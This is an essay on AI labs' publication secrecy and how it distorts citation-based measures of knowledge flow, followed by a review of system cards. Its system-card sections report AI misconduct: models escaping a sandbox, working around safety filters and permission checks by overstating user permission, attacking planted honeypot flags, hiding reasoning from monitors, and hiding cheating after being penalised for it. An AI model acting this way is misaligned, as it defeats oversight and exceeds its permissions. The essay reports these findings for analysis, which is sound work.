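Withholding the method also prevents public checking. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the July attack on HAWK was easy to verify, because anyone could run the code against a weaker version and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to verify, since a computer can check a formal proof but experts still have to check that it proves the right thing. Outsiders have no code to run or proof to check for the December findings, so they have to rely on governments. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

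Official statements have left the size of the danger unclear. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two US notices from 2 December. In one, three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while in the other, the National Security Agency alone described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both can be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but a reader who doesn't know the algorithm can't tell whether they are.

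Public attacks on cryptographic systems also help people decide which new ones to trust. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in July by Willison (2026), argued that AI had become good at breaking codes at an ideal time, because the world was choosing replacements for its old ones. The labs similarly wrote in December that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them. Other cryptographers can't yet test whether the withheld method, or some extension of it, would work against the replacements.

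The labs may be able to prove more without giving away the method. Cryptographers can publish a challenge that only someone with a working attack could solve, and the answer shows that the attack works but not how. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser helped invent, can convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. However, a public challenge would probably identify the weak algorithm, which the labs chose not to name.

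They gave no separate reason for withholding the discovery dates. Publishing the dates might help an adversary estimate how hard the problem is. It would also show how long the public went without a warning and give competitors some indication of how fast the labs' unreleased models are improving.

### What each motive would keep out of print

A lab rarely explains why it withheld a particular paper, and it may have several reasons. But each reason would lead it to withhold a different kind of research, and for a different length of time.

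| Motive | What would go missing | What the lab would still publish | When the missing work might appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | Methods that make models better or cheaper and that rivals could copy | Test scores, and research far from its products | When rivals have caught up |
| Legal risk and reputation | Evidence of harm, failed safeguards and unflattering comparisons | Favourable results, and problems that are already public | Perhaps never |
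| Safety | Details that would help someone cause harm | Warnings, defences and general findings | When defenders have fixed the problem |

Commercial and safety motives are hardest to tell apart when a lab withholds research that makes models more capable, since either could be the reason. Research that a lab would withhold for only one of these reasons is more informative. A cheaper way to serve chatbot customers, for example, is valuable to competitors but not very dangerous, so a lab that withholds it is probably protecting its business. The reported blocking of papers that made Gemini look bad fits the reputational motive, because a competitor could learn little from them about building a better model.

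The December findings will be another test of the safety argument. If Anthropic and OpenAI publish their methods once the vulnerable systems are out of use, that will be consistent with it. If they publish the attacks but still withhold the dates, or how their models found the attacks, commercial or reputational reasons will become more likely.

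## How missing papers distort measures of knowledge flow between labs

Because rival labs don't announce what they learn from each other, researchers usually estimate it by counting citations from one lab's papers to another's, or cross-lab papers, whose authors include staff of at least two competing frontier labs. Both counts cover only what the labs release. If cross-lab papers fall by half, the labs may be collaborating less, or just publishing less of their joint work.

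Anyone who uses these counts to measure knowledge flow is relying on something like

$$O=aE+v$$

where $E$ is the real exchange between the labs, $O$ is the number of joint papers or citations on record, $a$ is the fraction of the exchange that leaves a record, and $v$ is random error. As long as $a$ stays the same, a 30% fall in $O$ means that $E$ fell by about 30%. But $a$ depends partly on publication propensity, and several labs have reportedly changed their publication rules.

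### Patents as a paper trail

Economists were arguing about whether knowledge flows can be measured long before AI labs began publishing less. Paul Krugman wrote in *Geography and Trade* (1991) that knowledge flows "leave no paper trail", and preferred to explain industrial clusters by things he could measure, such as pools of skilled workers. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) replied in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* that some flows do leave a trail, because patents cite earlier patents.

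The three economists compared where citing patents came from with where the cited patents came from. That comparison alone would prove little, because if most chip designers live in California, Californian chip patents will often cite each other even if ideas travel freely. So they also looked at control patents, which covered similar technology but did not cite the original. The citing patents came from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the original more often than the controls did. This effect was especially strong for metropolitan areas, and it faded over time.

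The method works only if the controls are well matched. Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean objected in 2005 that the original technology classes were too broad. In response, *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* tried several measures of technological closeness when it repeated the comparison for patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006.

Even a well-matched citation is weak evidence that one person learned from another. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000), in *The Meaning of Patent Citations*, surveyed inventors and found that about half of patent citations did not correspond to any communication the inventors knew of.

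Joint papers have the opposite fault, since they miss most collaboration. Laudel (2002), in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, concluded from interviews with scientists that about half of research collaborations are invisible in formal publications and about a third receive only an acknowledgement. That leaves roughly one in six that could have led to co-authorship. The fraction may be quite different at AI labs, but Strauss and colleagues found a similar gap there, with "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and universities they studied, even though researchers constantly moved between the two.

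Undercounting of this kind doesn't distort a trend if the recorded fraction stays the same. If five in six collaborations go unrecorded every year, a doubling of collaboration will still double the count. But a change in that fraction would change the count even if the amount of collaboration stayed the same.

### The shrinking yardstick

*Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches, 1990) examines what happens when that fraction changes. Its model has the same form as the equation above, with patents in place of joint papers and new knowledge in place of exchange, and assumes that "some random fraction" of new knowledge gets patented.

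Economists found that differences in research spending accounted for about 90% of the variation in patents between companies, but that changes in spending accounted for only about 30% of the variation within the same companies over time. Patent counts are therefore a good way to tell a large research effort from a small one, but a much worse way to tell whether one company's effort has grown. Whether labs share less than they used to is also a question about change over time, the kind of comparison for which patents were the weaker measure.

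From the mid-1950s to 1987, domestic patent applications in the US hardly grew, while companies' research spending rose about 5% a year after inflation. Griliches estimated that either the propensity to patent or the efficiency with which research produced patents had been falling by 1% to 2% a year. He could not settle which, though he saw good reason to think that "the yardstick shrank", meaning that companies were patenting a smaller share of their inventions. Over 34 years, a decline at that rate adds up to between 29% and 50%. An AI lab can reduce its publishing by that much with one change to its publication rules.

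The US granted fewer and fewer patents for most of the 1970s because the Patent Office had fewer resources to process applications. In 1979 it had no budget to print the patents it had approved. Many people saw the fall in grants as a sign of technological decline, but total applications had fallen very little. Griliches called the decline a "bureaucratic mirage". When he calculated how many patents the office would have granted if it had always approved 65% of applications with the same delays, the decline disappeared.

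A lab's internal reviewers could create the same kind of false impression, but outsiders could not detect it in the same way, because labs don't publish the number of papers their staff submit for approval, as the Patent Office does for the applications it receives.

AI papers are also a worse measure than patents in one respect. When patenting becomes more expensive, Griliches reasoned, inventors mostly give up their least valuable patents, so the total value of patented inventions changes little. But a lab that withholds papers for commercial reasons holds back the ones that rivals would find most useful. If it withholds a tenth of its papers, rivals may lose much more than a tenth of what they could have learned.

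### Joint papers need two approvals

Imagine two labs that together run 400 solo projects a year, each inside one lab, and 20 joint projects. Each lab approves any given paper with probability $p$. A solo paper needs one approval and a joint paper needs two, so if the labs decide independently, a joint paper appears with probability $p^2$. The expected numbers of solo papers $S$ and joint papers $J$ are

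$$S=400p,\qquad J=20p^2$$

and joint papers make up this share of the total:

$$\frac{J}{J+S}=\frac{20p}{20p+400}$$

| | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Solo papers | 360 | 200 |
| Joint papers | 16.2 | 5 |
| Joint share | 4.3% | 2.4% |

When the labs become stricter about approving papers, solo papers fall by 44% and joint papers by 69%, even though researchers collaborate as much as before. Joint papers fall further because both labs must approve them. Using the share of joint papers instead of the raw count doesn't solve the problem, because when joint papers are rare, their share is almost proportional to $p$, the probability that a lab approves a paper.

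The more labs a paper involves, the less likely it is to be published, because each lab must approve it. If each lab independently approves a paper with probability $p$, almost three in four papers by three labs are published when $p$ is 0.9, but only one in eight when $p$ is 0.5. A paper that a lab writes with a university needs only one corporate approval. If all the labs became stricter at once, they would therefore appear to be shifting from collaborating with each other to collaborating with universities.

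A lab that objects to a joint paper could remove its employees' names and let the other lab publish it, perhaps with a line of thanks, instead of blocking it. If labs did this, with $p$ at 0.5, 5 of the 20 joint projects would appear as joint papers, 10 would appear as solo papers and 5 would not appear at all. The share would drop slightly further, to 2.3%, and databases would list only one lab for work that both had done.

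By the time a manager refuses to publish a joint paper, the researchers have worked together for months and learned from each other, so the refusal only hides that exchange from outsiders. If the manager refuses a solo paper, rivals don't learn the result, at least until someone who knows it changes jobs. A fall in solo papers therefore probably reflects some loss of knowledge flow, while a fall in joint papers may reflect none.

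### Secrecy can make labs look closer

The calculation above treats all research alike, but labs have stronger commercial reasons to withhold capability research than other work. Suppose 300 of the 400 solo projects are capability work, and the approval rate for those falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The approval rate for the other 100 solo projects and the 20 joint projects stays at 0.9 at each lab.

The labs now publish 90 capability papers and 90 other solo papers, along with the same 16.2 joint papers as before, so the joint share rises from 4.3% to 8.3%. This increase comes entirely from the labs withholding most of their capability research, but anyone who looked only at the share would think they had become almost twice as cooperative.

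This simplifies by assuming that none of the joint projects is capability work, but competitors do have more reason to cooperate on safety than on their next product. A policy like Anthropic's, which publishes safety research and holds back capability findings, would push the share in this direction.

The two distortions can also cancel out. If each lab's approval rate for joint papers fell to about 0.64 at the same time, about 8.1 joint papers would appear beside the 180 solo papers, and the share would be 4.3% again. An analyst would see no change in the share, even though the number of published papers of each kind had halved that year.

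### What an embargo does to yearly counts

An embargo moves papers from one year's count to another. Suppose a lab finishes ten papers a month and has always released them immediately, but on 1 January it begins to hold every paper for six months. That year it releases only the 60 papers it finishes between January and June. Every year after that, it releases 120 papers, 60 held over from the previous year and 60 finished between January and June.

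The starting date affects how the dip looks. If the embargo begins on 1 October, the lab releases 90 papers in the first year and 90 in the second, which could easily be mistaken for the start of a lasting decline. The count returns to 120 in the third year. If the embargo covers only a quarter of the papers, as a rule about "strategic" work might, the lab's count has a one-time loss of 15 papers, which few analysts would notice.

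The embargo keeps a growing lab's yearly count below what it would otherwise have been. If output rises by 50% a year, each later count will be about a sixth lower, because some of the papers released each year come from the previous year's smaller output. The count will still grow by 50% a year.

Joint papers are delayed more often than single-lab papers because either lab's embargo can hold them up. If each lab delays a random quarter of the papers it reviews, about 44% of joint papers will be delayed. Joint papers therefore make up a smaller share of published papers for a while, even though both labs eventually publish everything.

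Patent data can mislead in a similar way. In *The NBER Patent Citations Data File*, Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2001) counted successful US patents by the year of application. The count drops sharply for 1996 to 1999 only because the data stopped at the end of 1999, when many recent applications were still pending. In recent years, about 85% of successful applications had become patents within two years and about 95% within three, so they advised a "safety lag" of at least three years.

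Every patent in their data showed its grant date, and nearly all showed an application date too. A lab's paper normally shows only its release date, which can make knowledge seem to flow backwards. For example, lab A might finish a method in January and hold it until July. Lab B finds the same method independently and posts it in April. Before releasing its paper, lab A adds a reference to lab B's. Databases then show a citation from A to B, and someone tracing the idea would probably conclude that A learned it from B.

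### Citations go missing at both ends

A citation database can record that lab B used a result from lab A only if A publishes the result and B publishes the work that used it. B must also cite A's document, and the database must contain both documents and match the reference to the right one.

Citation counts can badly misrepresent who is learning from whom when labs publish different shares of their work. Suppose labs A and B each produce 100 useful results, and each uses every result the other publishes once in its own work. Lab A publishes 90% of its research and lab B publishes 30%. Lab B learns 90 things from A but publishes only 30% of the work that uses them, which produces 27 citations to A. Lab A learns 30 things from B and publishes 90% of the work that uses them, which also produces 27 citations. The citation counts are equal, though B has learned three times as much from A as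 A has from B.

In this example, a secretive lab gains from its rivals' openness, but the citation totals don't show it. Real labs will not match the example exactly, since they use some results many times and others never. But collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because a larger sample would be missing the same papers.

Publication databases miss citations both to and from documents they don't index. If an interpretability article exists only on a lab's website, a database may not count the papers that cite it and won't record the article's own references. If such an article cited ten papers from a rival lab, ten links between the two labs would be missing from the data.

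Adding the article by hand only partly restores the information, since a web post may come without a citation count, as OpenAI's InstructGPT post did. In a regression on which papers reached the top 1% by citations, Strauss and colleagues replaced missing values with zeros. If those values included citation counts, a widely cited article with no count would have been treated as uncited. Company papers still had about 4.5 times the odds of reaching the top 1%, so any such error probably made the companies' advantage look too small.

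Delays also make a company's share of self-citations look too high. Among patents granted from 1997 to 1999, Hall and colleagues found a median gap of nine years between a patent and the earlier patents it cited, but only five years when both had the same owner. Because outsiders' citations arrive later, self-citations make up too large a share of the citations a recent patent has received so far. An embargo would increase this bias for an AI lab because its employees can read and build on a paper months before outsiders see it.

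### Waiting for delayed papers

A fixed embargo distorts the measures only until the delayed papers come out. To count the papers that a lab finished in 2024 under a six-month embargo, an analyst needs the lab's releases through mid-2025 and must also allow time for databases to add them.

Waiting also helps to distinguish delayed papers from refused ones, which never appear. A fixed six-month embargo lowers a lab's paper count for one calendar year, or for two if it begins partway through the year. If the count is still low in the third year and the lab hasn't shrunk, the fixed embargo can't be the only cause. The lab may also be refusing papers, lengthening the embargo or giving its researchers less time to write, for example.

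### Separating subjects and types of document

Counting safety and capability papers separately removes the false rise in cooperation. In the example where capability papers disappeared, the labs published 90 other solo papers and 16.2 joint papers both before and after the change. Without the capability papers, the joint share is 15% in both years, which correctly shows no change in cooperation.

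That requires a reliable way to classify papers, because classification errors can create false trends. Griliches describes how a US government office assigned engine patents to both the car and aircraft industries. Japan then appeared to have a large and fast-growing number of aircraft patents, although its aircraft industry was rudimentary and almost all of the patents were for car engines. Similarly, an analyst who counted papers on training models with human feedback as safety research could report a surge in safety work whenever labs improved their chatbots.

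Different types of document also need separate counts. If a lab posts research on its website instead of submitting it to a conference, the conference total falls even though the lab is publishing no less. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues suspect large technology companies of doing this. But adding web posts to the conference total would overstate how much the lab shares if the posts leave out methods that conference papers would have explained. Reporting the two totals separately at least lets readers see when one type of document is replacing the other.

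If every paper faces the same approval rate, an analyst can also correct for double approval. Solo papers are proportional to $p$ and joint papers to $p^2$, so dividing joint papers by the square of solo papers removes $p$ altogether:

$$\frac{J}{S^2}=\frac{20p^2}{(400p)^2}=\frac{20}{400^2}=0.000125$$

In the first example, $16.2/360^2$ and $5/200^2$ both equal 0.000125, as they should if collaboration has not changed. The correction fails if only capability papers disappear, because the result is then $16.2/180^2$, or 0.0005, which is four times too high. It also requires the amount of solo research to stay the same, because doubling both solo and joint projects halves the ratio. It works best for a single subject over a short period, such as safety papers in the year before and the year after a new rule.

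### Comparing labs

Analysts could correct citation measures for missing papers by adapting the control-patent method that Jaffe and colleagues used in 1993. To test whether OpenAI is learning less from Google, they could compare OpenAI's papers with university papers on the same subjects from the same months. In an invented example, Google's papers supply 10% of the references in OpenAI's papers and 8% in the matched university papers. Google then withholds half its papers at random, and the figures fall to 5% and 4%. OpenAI's rate is still 1.25 times the universities' rate, so the comparison correctly shows that OpenAI's interest in Google's work has not fallen relative to the universities' interest.

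Google would not withhold papers at random. If it mainly held back methods that only a lab with a huge computing budget could use, OpenAI's citations of Google's work would fall further than the universities'. The ratio would then drop even if OpenAI's researchers read everything Google released as closely as ever. Less knowledge would flow to OpenAI, but because of Google's policy rather than a change in how much OpenAI learns from what it reads.

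A simpler method is to divide a document's citations by the average for documents of the same age. As Hall and colleagues explain, this treats a patent with 11 citations in a group that averages 10 as equal to one with 22 in a group that averages 20. The method removes any distortion that affects the whole group equally, such as a trend toward longer reference lists. But it also removes real changes, so if every lab began to share less in the same year, the adjusted figures would show no difference.

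With three or more labs, the pattern of joint papers could show which one had changed its rules. Let joint papers between labs A and B fall to 30% of their previous number, those between A and C to 50%, and those between B and C to 60%. If the amount of collaboration has stayed the same, only one explanation fits. Lab A now approves half as many of its papers as before, lab B approves 60% as many, and lab C has not changed. (The figures for A and B, multiplied together, give the 30%.)

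If this explanation is right, the number of solo papers from A should also have fallen by about half. If it hasn't, A may be working less with its rivals, or A may be stricter about joint papers than about its own. In practice, there may be too few cross-lab papers for this test to work. If two labs go from ten joint papers to three, the count has fallen to 30% of its earlier level, but one more paper would make it 40%.

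### How many projects five papers could represent

Where no correction is good enough, an analyst can still estimate a range. Suppose two labs released five joint papers last year and each lab approves between 50% and 90% of the papers it reviews. The analyst can estimate the number of joint projects by dividing five by the chance that both labs approve. If the labs decide independently, the estimate is between $5/0.9^2$, or about 6, and $5/0.5^2$, or 20.

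The decisions are probably not independent. Both labs review the same draft. A harmless paper will probably pass at both, and one that reveals a valuable training method could fail at both. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two decisions, the chance that both labs approve is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

| Correlation between approvals | Joint projects if $p=0.9$ | Joint projects if $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
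| 0 | 6.2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 10 |

The range narrows as the labs agree more, because the second lab less often blocks a paper that the first has approved. If they always agree, needing both approvals makes a joint paper no harder to publish than a solo paper, and five papers imply about 6 to 10 projects.

But the labs might also tend to disagree about whether to publish. If they test their models against each other, the lab whose model does worse may want to withhold a paper that the other wants to publish. With a correlation of −0.5 and an approval rate of 0.5, the estimate rises to 40 projects. If the labs always disagreed, they would never release a joint paper, however many joint projects they ran. So without an assumption about how the labs' decisions are related, outsiders can't infer an upper limit on joint projects from a small number of joint papers.

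Chance also widens the range, because 20 projects with a one-in-four chance of approval produce five papers only on average. If approvals are independent, the labs would release five papers or fewer about 2.6% of the time even with 43 projects. A conventional 95% interval would therefore run from 5 projects, if both labs approved them all, to about 43.

Even the lower figure is correct only if all five papers came from real collaboration. A researcher who moves from one lab to another during a project might list both employers on the paper, which would then count as a joint project.

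Labs could greatly narrow the range without revealing the research they withhold. If each lab published how many papers its staff submitted for approval and how many it approved, outsiders could estimate $p$ directly. If both labs had approval rates between 0.8 and 0.9 and made their decisions independently, five joint papers would imply 6 to 8 projects instead of 6 to 20. Ideally the labs would report joint papers separately, since reviewers may treat them differently. The figures would still leave out projects that researchers never wrote up because they expected a refusal.

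## What system cards, technical reports and blog posts disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish fewer papers than they used to, but they still issue long documents with each major model, and their researchers post studies on company websites. Whether these make up for the missing papers depends on what a reader can use them for. Rival labs mostly want to repeat the training, while critics mostly want to repeat the tests, so a document can be very useful to one group and nearly useless to the other.

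### Three safety documents from autumn 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic tested the model in seven areas and ran most of the tests itself. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

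Anthropic also reports unfavourable findings. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and read files outside it. When used at Anthropic, the model occasionally worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low".

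OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. The card mostly compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated office work, Astra did something harmful that nobody wanted, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised payment, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. When OpenAI gave both models its policy on asking for approval, the rates fell to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. But Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there.

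Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is longer than the model cards Google also issues, followed in October. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google describes how attackers might use the model, assesses its capabilities and covers testing by outsiders. It also discusses whether the model noticed it was being tested and whether it underperformed on purpose. In a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it chose its weapons scenarios using public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement. It called the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little past data.

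| | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Weapons, hacking, automated AI research, harmful requests, honesty, model welfare | Hacking, jailbreaks, deception, health advice, protection of teenagers | Weapons, hacking, awareness of being tested |
| Failures and weaknesses | Sandbox escape, workarounds of safety filters, less honesty under pressure | Some ignored warnings, evasion of monitors when told to evade them | Possible deliberate underperformance, as a subject of testing |
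| Safeguards | Filters on risky biology and hacking requests, approved access to the looser version | Encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all use with tools | Filters during use, account enforcement, monitoring of the model, approved access |
| Space for training | About one page | Two short paragraphs | About one page |

### A page or less on training

Anthropic trained the model on a "proprietary mix" of web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It removed duplicates, filtered the data, and then tuned the model to follow the values in Claude's constitution, a document describing how the model should behave. The training section gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and explains how Anthropic's web crawler treats website owners. It doesn't give the model's size, architecture, computing power or amount of training data.

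OpenAI's section on data and training has three paragraphs, the last of which is about how to read older models' scores. In the other two, OpenAI discloses that it filtered diverse datasets and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train Astra to reason. Google puts its page on training in a chapter about safety mitigations, which suggests that it treats training mainly as a safeguard.

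The training sections of system cards change very little from one model to the next. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of Anthropic's November system card, covers training in one sentence, which reports no meaningful differences from earlier cards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, had already listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. If the description of training stays the same while the models improve, it can't include the changes that made them better.

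Readers can learn a little more about training from the safety chapters. OpenAI describes using an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra to resist malicious instructions. In one set of tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to see whether the resistance carried over. Another lab would learn that the approach seems to work and could copy the test, but it would still have to find the right amount and mix of training itself.

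### The end of parameter counts

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index report, found that frontier labs had stopped reporting parameter counts. They also no longer disclose training code or how long training took for several of the largest systems.

Missing parameter counts distort the apparent trend in model size. According to Stanford HAI, reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but that average covers only the developers that still report them. The trend would look just as flat if the frontier labs had tripled the size of their models without disclosing it. Researchers know more about training compute, which they can estimate from outside and which has continued to rise.

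Labs that disclose only that they filtered their training data are probably withholding something more useful to rivals than a parameter count. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, performs about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to pruning, deduplication and careful selection of data.

### Repeating the tests

Critics can check some of the results in system cards fairly easily. HealthBench Professional, for example, is a public test of how well models help clinicians. Long answers tend to score higher on it, so OpenAI adjusts for length:

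$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{raw score}-1.47\times\frac{\text{characters}-2000}{500}$$

Astra's raw score was 68.2 and its answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the penalty is about 3.5 points, which gives the 64.7 that OpenAI reports. A critic with access to the model could also rerun the whole test. This would have been worthwhile, because OpenAI discovered that it had set up its HealthBench evaluations incorrectly and revised Astra's scores 19 days after publication.

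OpenAI's honeypot test is much harder to repeat. OpenAI designed it after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The test uses the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark in which a model has to retrieve a hidden "flag" from a target system. OpenAI planted a second flag in the equipment running the test. A well-behaved model should leave the second flag alone, even after repeatedly failing to reach the first.

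GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flags 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time. Outsiders could build a similar test from OpenAI's description but could not easily reproduce these figures, because OpenAI tested the models without the hacking safeguards that apply in normal use. OpenAI warns that Astra's score of zero on two planted services doesn't show that it would respect every boundary elsewhere.

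Even when a system card gives a detailed result, it may not explain the company's conclusion. Mowshowitz quotes the November card on an exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 for difficult biology projects. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what result would have crossed it.

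*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of documents from four developers, argues that readers should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, readers get "a summary of institutional judgement", however frank the document is. In the biology exercise, the missing step is the rule that turns 15 days and a 3 out of 10 into a decision.

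### DeepSeek's R1 report

Reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often have the opposite strengths. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with a technical report in January 2025. DeepSeek has released newer models since, but R1 is a useful comparison because its report explains how to train a model to reason with reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's card covers in one paragraph.

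DeepSeek had a model write a group of answers to the same problem, usually in mathematics or coding, and used simple rules to reward the correct ones. It then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $A_i$ is the answer's advantage and std is the standard deviation. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 point, while the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. An early version of the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a difficult American mathematics competition through this method, without first being trained on any worked solutions.

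DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed, which could save a rival months of work. It did not release its training data or training code, so Hugging Face started a public project to reconstruct them. Even so, a competent lab could learn much more about building a reasoning model from R1's report than from any of the three safety documents of autumn 2026.

The R1 report was much weaker on risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude 4 Opus, covering 16 pages of its system card, and none for R1. DeepSeek added a safety assessment two months later, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In this case, review seems to have produced information that the company had not volunteered.

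Open weights also let outsiders fill some of the gaps. A biologist worried about R1, for example, can download the model and test it without DeepSeek's help. But outsiders can't work out how Anthropic trained Claude from 16 pages of test results.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT try to measure companies' overall disclosure with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It gives each company up to 100 points for disclosing information about its main model, in 15 areas that include training data, access to the model and monitoring after release. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025.

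Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers revised their indicators for the first time since 2023, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all ranked in the bottom half.

Adding new companies can't account for the whole drop in the average score from 58 to 40. The thirteen scores total about 520, and Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. Even if Alibaba and DeepSeek had also scored 14, the other nine companies would have averaged about 52. It is unclear how much of the remaining fall came from the new indicators.

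The ranking of companies is better evidence, because a harder test does not by itself change who comes first. Among the six companies that the researchers scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI were first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025, and the researchers point to a specific change in its behaviour: it published no technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs rose from second to last to first over the same two years, so falling disclosure was not inevitable. (New indicators can still favour some companies over others, which is a reason not to read too much into small changes in rank.)

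IBM scored highest, with 95. It was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. Companies with open models did better on average, but Stanford HAI describes DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as "quite opaque". The index also covers risks, energy use and effects on society, so a company can publish a detailed account of its training, as DeepSeek did for R1, and still score poorly.

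### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A safety document is also less useful if it arrives long after the model. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that documents were "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) found that none had appeared a week later.

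Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. An AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Fortune reported that the expert was also concerned about versions that developers have tuned for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the base model. A longer document, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they objected to the delay, the thin account of outside testing and Google's refusal to confirm whether government agencies had taken part. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. In response to the complaint, it also told Nolan that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, which supplied some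 of the missing information.

Much of the disagreement was about when a model counts as released. Google called the March version a preview and had said its detailed report would come with the final version. But the public could already use the preview, and any harm it caused would have been just as real. The lawmakers asked Google to treat public access as the start of deployment and to commit to a timetable. Their definition suits a safety report better, because the report's main purpose is to inform people before they rely on the model.

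OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Meta published a card for Llama 4, but it was about as short as Google's first one. Companies' promises to publish such documents leave them a lot of room to decide which models to cover and when. Laws in California and the European Union are now meant to address this problem.

### Research posts

The labs' research posts can reveal much more about a single question than a system card does. In March 2025 Anthropic posted two long articles about how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answers. Its researchers built a more readable approximation of parts of the model, then mapped which internal features influenced which others. Two months later Anthropic released code for drawing these maps for small open models, including one of Google's. Outsiders could then test and improve the method, but they could not check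 the findings about Haiku.

The same month, OpenAI reported that it had trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and used GPT-4o to read the model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When OpenAI penalised the model for thinking about cheating, the model often went on cheating but stopped writing about it. Any lab could act on this warning, and a rival with its own reasoning model could run a similar experiment. University researchers would have had much more trouble testing the result, because OpenAI kept the model and its training tasks private.

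Blog posts are also a good place for negative results, which are hard to publish at conferences. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts people can understand, had done worse than a much simpler method at spotting harmful requests. The team said it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders, and other researchers could reconsider their plans without waiting months for a conference decision.

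Publishing this quickly means skipping outside review, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the short updates from its interpretability team like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a finished paper. The warning is sensible, but people who quote the results elsewhere can easily leave it out.

Some blog posts mainly introduce a longer document. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach on the company's blog in the same month as its full safety report. An analyst who counted both as publications would count much of the same work twice.

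### Edits after publication

Anthropic and OpenAI now record many of the changes they make to system cards after publication, and some of these changes correct significant mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The next day it removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, to match the latest version of that group's report.

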